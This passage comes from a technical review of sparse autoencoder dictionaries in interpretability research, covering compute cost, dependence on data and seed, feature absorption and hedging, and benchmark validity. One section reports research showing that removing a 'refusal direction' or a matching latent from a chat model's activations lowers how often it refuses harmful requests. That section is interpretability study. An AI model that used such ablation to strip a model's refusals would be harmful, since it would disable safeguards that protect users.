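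Checking dictionaries can take much longer than training them, as the audit shows. Chanin scored 232 snapshots of 16 dictionaries, taken at different points in training, and a further set of dictionaries trained on synthetic data. According to Shi and colleagues, evaluation took about 500 to 650 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, against about 84 hours for training the dictionaries. An ordinary user would not need an audit this large, but someone who proposes a new design has to compare it with existing ones over several seeds, and ideally with control dictionaries that have random directions. Evaluation is much faster where the right answers are known. For small models that play chess or Othello, Shi and colleagues report that it takes under five minutes per dictionary, though it covers only the board properties that researchers thought to list.

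### Running dictionaries beside the model

Monitoring a model in use requires encoding each activation as the model computes it. The decoder adds little, because only the columns for active latents matter, and someone who just wants to read the latents doesn't need it at all. The encoder normally has to compute a value for every latent. For one dictionary of 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, that involves about 38 million weights per token, or 1.4% of the model's own parameters. With all 78 dictionaries it involves 2.8 billion, which roughly doubles the computation per token. At 65,536 latents, the dictionaries would need more than four times as much computation as the model. (The real slowdown would depend on hardware and on how well the software overlaps the two.)

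Dictionaries add proportionally more computation to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token. One model in *Qwen-Scope* has 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token. The encoders in its wider set of dictionaries, one per layer, have about 13 billion weights in total, all used on every token.

Analysing a single prompt can also take a lot of computation. An attribution graph, which shows how latents influenced one another and the output on one prompt, needs latents at every layer. Google's team warns in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that such work can require very large amounts of computation on larger models, and suggests that users may prefer dictionaries of 16,000 latents to those of 262,000. The smaller dictionaries need less computation but give a less detailed analysis.

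### Cheaper designs

An expert-routed dictionary splits its latents into several smaller dictionaries and trains a router to send each activation to one of them. With 16 smaller dictionaries of equal size, the encoder does about a sixteenth of the computation for each activation. Memory use doesn't fall, because all the latents still have to be stored. The design can also lead to duplicate latents, because a feature that occurs in activations sent to different dictionaries needs its own latent in each one.

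*Group-SAE* (2024) trains one dictionary for each group of layers. In a network of 24 layers, groups of four would cut the number of residual-stream dictionaries from 24 to six. But a shared latent has the same direction in every layer of its group. If a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, the dictionary has to approximate the feature or use several latents for it.

Training can start from an existing dictionary instead of random weights. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took dictionaries trained on the base models and continued training them on chat conversations. They also built their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. Joining the single-layer dictionaries produced many near-copies of the same latent at different layers, so they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they kept, excluded the most similar latents in later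 layers. They then gradually reduced the number of active latents during training.

At the end of training, the directions in one such crosscoder were still fairly close to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations to what the larger dictionary needed. It could also mean that training stayed near its starting point even though a different solution was available. Comparing this crosscoder with others trained from scratch would help to separate these explanations, but the method is meant to avoid training from scratch.

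Another option is to store numbers with fewer bits. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared eleven ways of doing this for one dictionary design on Gemma 2 2B, with 32,768 latents and 500 million tokens. Problems appeared when the optimizer's running averages were stored in low precision, and they affected rare, unusually large activations more than typical ones. Changing the rounding method recovered most of what was lost. Someone checking only the average error could easily have missed the problem, because it showed up at sequence-start positions, which were deliberately left out of training.

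### Who pays, and what happens with larger models

The usual reply to concerns about cost is that a suite of dictionaries needs to be trained only once, and there is good evidence that researchers reuse them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* trained 162 dictionaries but evaluated over 600, and the studies of reconstruction error by Engels and colleagues and by Zaher and colleagues used hundreds of published dictionaries. Many applications also need only one layer. A researcher who wants to detect or steer towards a single topic can use one existing dictionary with almost no training, although training a simple probe from scratch would usually take less compute than training a dictionary from scratch.

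Reuse is limited because each dictionary is trained on a particular model's activations. Google released its suite of dictionaries for Gemma 3 less than 17 months after the one for Gemma 2, and had to collect new activations and train new dictionaries for it. Outside researchers can't train dictionaries for a closed model, so its developer would have to pay for the training.

Nobody knows how the relative cost changes as models grow. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether it rises more or less than in proportion to model size. Some simple arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. If an activation has d dimensions and a dictionary has r latents for each of them, the dictionary has about 2rd² parameters. A standard transformer layer has about 12d², so with one dictionary per layer

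dictionary parameters / model parameters ≈ r / 6

Model size drops out of this ratio as long as r stays fixed. The releases in *Qwen-Scope* roughly fit the formula. For the models that use all their weights on every token, r is always 16, and one dictionary per layer has about 2.2 times the parameters of the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.0 times those of the 27-billion-parameter one. (The formula gives 2.7, partly because it ignores word embeddings.)

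Relative training compute also depends on the number of tokens. If dictionaries continue to need around 8 billion tokens while pretraining uses trillions, their share of the total could stay small or even fall. It could rise instead if larger models represent many more features per dimension, because r would then have to grow. Getting much lower error would also require a much larger r, since error falls slowly with width. Using r = 16 for every model keeps the budget predictable, but 16 may not be enough for the largest one.

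Sharkey and colleagues suggest training models that are easier to decompose, to avoid the double expense of training a model and then decomposing it. Many of the attempts they reviewed had not matched the performance of ordinary models, so this approach could make interpretation less expensive but the models less capable.

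## How far does the result depend on the training data and the random seed?

Reusing a published dictionary avoids training a new one, but the dictionary may reflect its training text as much as the network. It may also depend on the seed, the number that determines the random weights at the start of training. Researchers have tested both possibilities by changing only the text or only the seed.

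The dependence on text follows from the training loss, which is an average over the stored activations. Suppose that a feature is present on a fraction p of the training tokens, that it adds a vector of squared length s² when present, and that no existing latent captures any of it. A new latent that captures it perfectly lowers the average squared error by about

p × s²

If the feature never occurs in the training text, p is zero and the latent brings no benefit, however clearly the network represents the feature on other text. The benefit is also small for rare features, so training favours common ones. Different training text changes p for every feature, and so changes the dictionary even when the network is the same.

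### Refusals in a chat model

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested the effect of training data using refusal, a behaviour that matters for safety. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Arditi and others had found a "refusal direction" in such models. Researchers compute it by averaging the activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the same average for harmless ones. Removing this direction from every activation makes the model refuse less often. A good dictionary should be able to express the direction with a few latents.

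Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One used the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On each kind of text, the SAE trained on it explained about six percentage points more variance than the other SAE did.

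| Training text | Variance explained on conversations | Variance explained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

On conversations, the dictionary trained on web text still recovered 95.1% of the loss, compared with 96.2% for the one trained on chat data. Someone who looked only at these scores would probably have considered the web-text dictionary usable.

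The gap between the two dictionaries was much larger for the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues ranked each dictionary's latents by how much their average activity differed between harmful and harmless instructions, then fitted a weighted sum of the top-ranked latents to the direction. A single latent from the chat dictionary fitted the direction at least as well as 32 from the web-text dictionary. The chat latent fires on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses. The top-ranked web-text latent fires mostly at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next one fires on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

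The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction seems to mark mentions of harm in general, since it often fires on words such as "bomb". On 100 harmful instructions, removing its direction from the model reduced refusals less than removing the chat latent's direction did. Removing the chat latent's direction even worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training, to compare the effects of the text and the network. The base-model dictionary trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on web text, so for this task the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model version.

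They attribute this to the rarity of harmful instructions in web text, although text about harm is common. If so, a much wider dictionary trained on web text might contain a refusal latent, but they didn't test this. They also used only one small model and one SAE design. They trained each dictionary only once, so differences between seeds could account for part of the gap. Even so, they concluded that a general-purpose SAE, trained once and reused for any task, now seemed much less likely than they had hoped.

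Training on text from the relevant domain has also helped in other work. Kissane and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bricken and others that added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training data. The dictionary learned more latents related to bioweapons, and classifiers built on it improved. This remedy requires researchers to know in advance which topic they care about, which is a problem if they hope to discover unexpected features.

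A latent that works on one dataset may also work less well on another, because the same concept can appear in different forms. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied this with "answerability", a model's ability to recognise whether a question can be answered. They tested latents from Gemma 2 dictionaries on varied question datasets. Linear probes, classifiers trained directly on activations, outperformed the latents, at least within a domain.

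### More text from the same source

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training text but not its source. They trained four SAE designs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, collected as each model processed web pages from FineWeb. They kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the activations, giving training sets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They then compared the smaller runs with the 500-million-token run on the SAEBench tests and latent by latent.

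Reconstruction was modestly worse after 5 million tokens than after the full run, and almost as good after 25 million. The accuracy of detecting a named concept from one latent changed little with more data. Scores showed no consistent trend for automated interpretability or for tests that edit latents to change one behaviour and leave others alone. The lack of a trend is weak evidence that more data doesn't help, because the tests are imperfect. Chanin judged that, at their standard settings, two of the tests (targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal) are unfit for evaluating SAEs.

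The latents themselves kept changing. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a smaller run with one in the full run. They counted a pair as a match if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same pairing, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token.

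| Training tokens | ReLU latents matched | BatchTopK latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Two BatchTopK dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well and have very few latents in common. Without the similarity threshold, the encoder and decoder pairings already agreed for 67% of BatchTopK latents at 5 million tokens. Some of that agreement may arise because both runs seem to have begun from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with thousands of latents.

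Ghosh and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which activations to keep. Random selection preserved the original mix. Farthest-point sampling favours unusual activations because it repeatedly picks the one farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, the activations it chose were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream. Dictionaries trained on them reconstructed less well than those trained on the random selection, but scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons. The network was the same in both cases, so the choice of data alone can change the interpretability score.

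### The text or the network?

A latent can match a clear pattern in the text without matching anything the network learned. Language is sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages. A network with random weights still turns each token into a consistent vector, so its activations carry some of this structure. An SAE trained on these activations could recover that structure and produce latents that are easy to describe.

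In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted TopK dictionaries to trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of those models with random weights, using 100 million tokens of text. They then ran an automated interpretability test on 100 latents per dictionary, in which a language model used its description of a latent to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated it.

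In many settings, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones and had similar reconstruction. In the largest model, the two sets of interpretability scores overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. Scores fell almost to chance. The high scores therefore depended on consistent input from the text, but could arise without training the network.

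The latents of trained and random models still differed in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a latent that responds to a single token is easy to describe correctly, for example as "fires on the word 'the'".

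Bolukbasi and others showed in 2021 that the choice of text can also mislead a human reader. As Shi and colleagues describe the study, the team took single coordinates of the sentence embeddings produced by BERT, an early language model, and looked at the sentences with the highest values in each of four text collections. For one coordinate, the top sentences from three collections led to three confident but incompatible descriptions. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for real coordinates and in 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences.

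These patterns were real, but they came partly from the way similar sentences cluster in the embedding space. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction form a cluster, and which cluster it is depends on the text collection. The study examined BERT's coordinates, not SAE latents, but researchers often describe latents from their top examples in the same way. Testing a description on a second collection can show that it fits only the first, though it can't show whether the network uses the direction.

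Some tests distinguish trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and others, cited by Heap and colleagues, found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Such tests check for known properties of the board rather than whether a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues add that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be sparse in the input, whereas concepts in language often are. Bricken and colleagues also found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer language models. This fits Heap and colleagues' finding that random versions of small models scored relatively low, and that the gap with trained models narrowed as models got larger.

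*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports another test that distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from a random version of it. The test is to retrain dictionaries with different seeds and check which latents reappear. On the trained network, a large share reappeared in nearly every run. On the random one, that share fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score well.

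### Runs that differ only in the seed

Even on trained networks, many latents are not found again when a dictionary is retrained with a different seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no fixed order, so they used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a latent as common to both runs if the two pairings agreed and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, the runs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share was 30%.

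Many of the unmatched latents had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description identified active passages with 86.5% accuracy. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more runs were added, and with nine seeds about 35% of latents still appeared in only one dictionary. A researcher who trains a single SAE is therefore likely to miss some interpretable latents that another run would find.

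Other studies report very different levels of agreement. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents each. Shi and colleagues report that 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found less than 2% in common across three runs.

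| Study | Network | Latents | Design | Similarity of at least 0.7 required in | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | 3,072 | ReLU | Decoder | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | TopK | Decoder | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | TopK | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | TopK | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
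| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | TopK | Encoder and decoder | Under 2% |

Width accounts for some of the spread. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents to dictionaries for the same network. (Width also changes which latents a dictionary contains when the seed stays the same.)

Stability also depends on the SAE design. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. On GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and about 60 active, 81% of ReLU latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. JumpReLU fell between the two. However, the ReLU dictionary explained only 83% of the variance, while TopK explained 89%. TopK dictionaries also became less stable when more latents were allowed to be active.

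The matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is lenient. Two directions that just meet it are about 45 degrees apart, and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Raising the threshold lowered agreement in every design that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. Requiring each latent to have its own partner seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same results when several latents could share a partner, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

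Length of training also affects how well seeds agree. Liu (*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*) found that in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. A researcher who stops training when the loss levels off may therefore stop before the latents are stable. Longer training doesn't remove the problem completely. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

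Finally, dictionaries can agree because they started from the same initial values. Archetypal SAEs restrict each dictionary direction to a mixture of real data points, and earlier work reported that this made them much more stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that all the runs in that comparison started from the same decoder directions, which came from clustering the data, so the dictionaries agreed perfectly before training. When the runs started from independent directions, the restriction didn't bring them closer together during training. The same issue affects comparisons within Google's first Gemma Scope suite, because all its dictionaries started from the same seed, according to Paulo and Belrose.

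### What the unstable latents have in common

The disagreement would matter less if unstable latents were just noise, and individually they do seem to matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents also concerned spelling more often, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

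But unstable latents also have a structure that reappears across runs. If many features lie in one plane, different sets of directions can describe that plane about equally well, so each run may produce a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time.

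In GPT-2, the directions that best summarised the unstable latents of one run also summarised those of other runs well. This is less striking than it would be for a small subspace, because the unstable latents effectively spanned about 60% of the space's dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked about as well on another, which is stronger evidence of similarity between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

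If their account is right, a description of one unstable latent applies only to that dictionary, though a finding about the subspace it belongs to could hold across runs. The benefit of more data would also be limited. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on part of the data approach the full-data dictionary as the data grow, but only if the training objective has a single best dictionary and training finds it. If many dictionaries are equally good, adding text won't reduce them to one.

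Adding a penalty on large weights can make the choice less arbitrary. With this penalty, Jedryszek and Crook raised the share of common latents from under 2% to about 35% of those still in use. But around 90% of the latents died, and the two researchers suspect that much of the benefit came from having a smaller dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, but the method requires the extra runs first. The further training also made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

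## Does sparsity find the units that the network itself uses?

A latent that reappears in every training run may still not match anything the network uses. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, on the assumption that the sparsest accurate description uses the same features as the network. Researchers have found four ways this assumption can fail, all of which can lower the training loss. In splitting, several narrow latents represent one feature. In absorption, the latent for a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. In composition, one latent represents a combination of features. In hedging, a dictionary with too few latents blends features that tend to occur together.

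### How absorption lowers the loss

Absorption affects features in a hierarchy, where a parent feature is present whenever its child is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "is the word 'short'". Suppose the parent has direction f₁, the child has direction f₂ at right angles to it, and each has a strength of 1 whenever it is present. The parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 20%.

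A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. In an absorbing dictionary, the parent latent's encoder direction is f₁ − f₂, where f₁ is the parent feature's direction and f₂ is the child's. When both features are present, their contributions cancel and the parent latent does not activate. The child latent then adds f₁ + f₂ to the reconstruction, which includes the missing parent direction.

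| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful dictionary (parent latent, child latent) | Absorbing dictionary (parent latent, child latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 30% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 20% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Neither | 50% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average penalty | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, so the absorbing one has the lower loss for any positive λ. These figures assume that the direction f₁ + f₂ keeps its length of √2. If every direction must have length one, the child latent needs a strength of √2, and the absorbing dictionary's penalty rises to 0.3 + 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.58, still below the faithful dictionary's 0.7. Penalising the number of active latents instead of their strengths wouldn't help, because the faithful dictionary uses 0.7 latents per input on average and the absorbing one uses 0.5.

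Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prove in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that the sparsity penalty falls steadily along a range of dictionaries from faithful to fully absorbing. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this range, so it doesn't show that absorption is the best solution overall. But training did produce absorption in a simulation with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorbed the parent when one feature became the child of another. The features' directions didn't overlap, so absorption can happen without superposition.

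Absorption can happen even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the child appeared without the parent in 5% of its occurrences, the parent latent's activation still fell from 1 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both. Absorption can therefore be partial, with the latent firing too weakly on some inputs instead of not firing at all.

### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They prompted it with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. Then they searched Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries for the latent that best matched each probe.

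They scored probes and latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it catches). A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. No dictionary's latents scored as well as the probes. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in sparser dictionaries, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with a high L0.

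One latent in a layer-3 dictionary scored 0.81 for words that start with S. It did not activate on "short", although the probe for S classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

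The model relied on this contribution. Shi and colleagues report that removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the letter S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed only the part of the "short" latent that lay outside the probe's direction, there was no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some for small Llama and Qwen models. They defined its rate as the share of words for which the probe identifies the letter correctly, but none of the main latents activate and a single other latent represents the letter instead. The average rate reached about 35% in some dictionaries and rose with width and sparsity.

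The true rate could be higher, because the measure ignores cases where several latents jointly encode the letter or the main latent fires weakly. It could also count some cases wrongly, since it depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and they gave no false-positive rate. The measure doesn't work beyond layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token. Spelling is also only one task, and its hierarchy is unusually clear.

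Still, absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. The examples on which the latent fires most strongly can all be correct, and looking at those examples won't reveal the inputs on which it should have fired but didn't.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but narrowing them causes a different error. Suppose the parent and child from the earlier example have to share a single latent. If that latent points exactly along the parent, it reconstructs the parent-only inputs perfectly but misses the child completely, for an average squared error of 0.2. If it points along 2f₁ + f₂, it makes a small error on every input that contains the parent, but the average squared error is only 0.1. (Both figures leave out offsets and the sparsity penalty.) The best single latent therefore mixes in some of the child, even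 on inputs where the child is absent.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace this effect to the reconstruction term of the loss. It appears when features are correlated and outnumber the dictionary's latents, and it gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. They consider it almost certain that both conditions hold for dictionaries trained on language models, and they suspect hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods.

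Shi and colleagues note that a network may itself merge correlated features, in which case a latent that blends them would describe the network correctly. To tell whether a blend comes from the network or only from the dictionary, we need evidence about both.

### Splitting, composition and the choice of width

Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three latents in a wider dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. The Gemma dictionaries similarly have separate latents for tokens that start with uppercase and lowercase L. Such splits may show real distinctions that the narrower dictionary was too coarse to represent. Cunningham and colleagues took this view of their apostrophe latents, which became specific to different contexts. This kind of splitting does little harm because researchers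 can easily find the pieces and add them together.

But a dictionary can also split features when there is no finer structure to find. Makelov and colleagues used artificial data from two equally common clouds of points in 100 dimensions, each spread evenly in all directions around its centre, so there were only two true features, one per cloud. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. More data would not reverse this result, because the comparison doesn't depend on a particular sample of points. Presumably the extra latents capture some of the spread around the centres, which two latents can't.

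Something similar may happen in real networks. In a GPT-2 small task with two names, the names can appear in only two orders, but the same researchers' SAE spread this attribute over at least ten latents. The latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no clear meaning. Splitting alone is therefore weak evidence for finer features. The evidence would be stronger if the split latents affected the model differently, but Shi and colleagues found no study that shows this for the name-order latents.

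Composition has a similar cause. Using one latent for "blue square" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using separate latents for "blue" and "square", even if the network stores colour and shape separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). Retraining with another seed already gives evidence against uniqueness, so their new methods test completeness by looking for missing features and atomicity by looking for combined ones.

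One test of completeness moved latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two for Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2, a transplanted latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. These latents carried information that the narrower dictionary lacked. Adding more similar latents usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice, but they could replace the latents they resembled. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all the dissimilar latents cut the squared error by about 10%.

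Some latents in the wider dictionaries each resembled several latents in the narrower one, which suggested that they were combinations. To test whether latents could be split into smaller units, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It decomposed a latent for Einstein, for example, into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In the case that Shi and colleagues describe, a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents explained about 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions, using about four latents for each direction.

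The transplants are good evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete. The evidence from the meta-SAE is weaker, because the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained and, like the dictionary it analyses, is trained to produce sparse descriptions. It also works only on the dictionary's weights, so it can't show whether the network uses "Einstein" as one unit or several. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task.

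### Tests with known answers

Researchers who generate the activations themselves can check a dictionary against the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this for four designs. Three of them, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a nested design), recovered 7 to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance, as described earlier. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All the dictionaries had the correct number of latents and the correct L0 of 20, so a poor choice of either can't explain the low recovery.

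The gap between designs was much larger when every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered three and still explained about 67% of the variance. The right directions were clearly learnable from the data, but most designs found other directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because it strictly limits how many features can be active on each input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. The test used features that occur independently, so it can't measure absorption, which TopK dictionaries also show.

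Board games provide known answers without artificial activations. A network that learns to predict moves in chess or Othello has to keep track of the board, and the move record shows exactly what is on it. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used properties such as "there is a knight on F3" in two tests. Coverage is how well the best single latent classifies each property. Board reconstruction uses every latent that was at least 95% precise for a property on one set of games, and predicts that property in new games whenever any of these latents fires. Shi and colleagues give the best results for chess:

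| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionary for a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries did far better on the trained network than on the random one, but they missed information that linear probes recovered. Some gap is to be expected, because the probes had labels to learn from. The dictionaries also did much better on reconstruction than on coverage. Splitting would produce this pattern, in which many latents are reliable when they fire but each covers only some of the cases.

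A score can be misleading even when the correct answers are known. At layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, dictionaries scored 0.52 on reconstructing the board because many pieces are still on their starting squares. Excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01.

### Can benchmarks tell good dictionaries from bad ones?

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they depend on indirect scores. The scores in *SAEBench* conflict on whether wider dictionaries are better. Shi and colleagues report that going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka.

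Chanin checked several of the scores on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, many in hierarchies. Chanin compared 35 trained dictionaries with a perfect one, built from the true directions and exact strengths of 4,096 of the features. One of the tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and measures how far removing a few latents corrects it. At the test's standard setting, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents removed, dictionaries closer to the ground truth tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

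Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a named concept, tracked the true quality much better, but its scores neared their maximum too early to separate better dictionaries from worse ones. In the standard version, almost every trained dictionary detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

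Similar dictionaries are even harder to compare. Chanin trained four variants of one design on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who tests a small design change by running the benchmark once could easily adopt it because of a lucky seed.

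Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores require learned directions at all. They trained some dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with directions fixed at random values, and others with directions constrained to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The near-random dictionaries explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and had latent descriptions that were almost as accurate (0.88 against 0.90). They also did as well on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

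These results are less damaging than they seem, because "near-random" still allows a lot of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that value, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoders were also free to learn.

Completely fixed directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, but they matched ordinary dictionaries in one comparison on sparse probing with a single latent (0.70 for both). Among more than 70,000 latents, some will fit a given concept by chance, so this score can be high even without learned directions.

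Trained dictionaries outperform their controls more clearly in other comparisons. When probes could use five latents instead of one, the gap grew to 3 to 8% of the trained score. Makelov and colleagues tried to change GPT-2 small's answers in the task with two names by editing only a few latents, and a dictionary with fixed random directions did this much less well than trained ones. The chess results also show a large advantage over a control, but in that control the network was random, not the dictionary. So dictionary learning does find real structure, but several popular scores are poor measures of how much.

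### What theory says about recovery

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders as versions of one optimisation problem. Their analysis starts from the method's main assumptions, that features are directions that add together and that feature strengths are never negative and usually zero.

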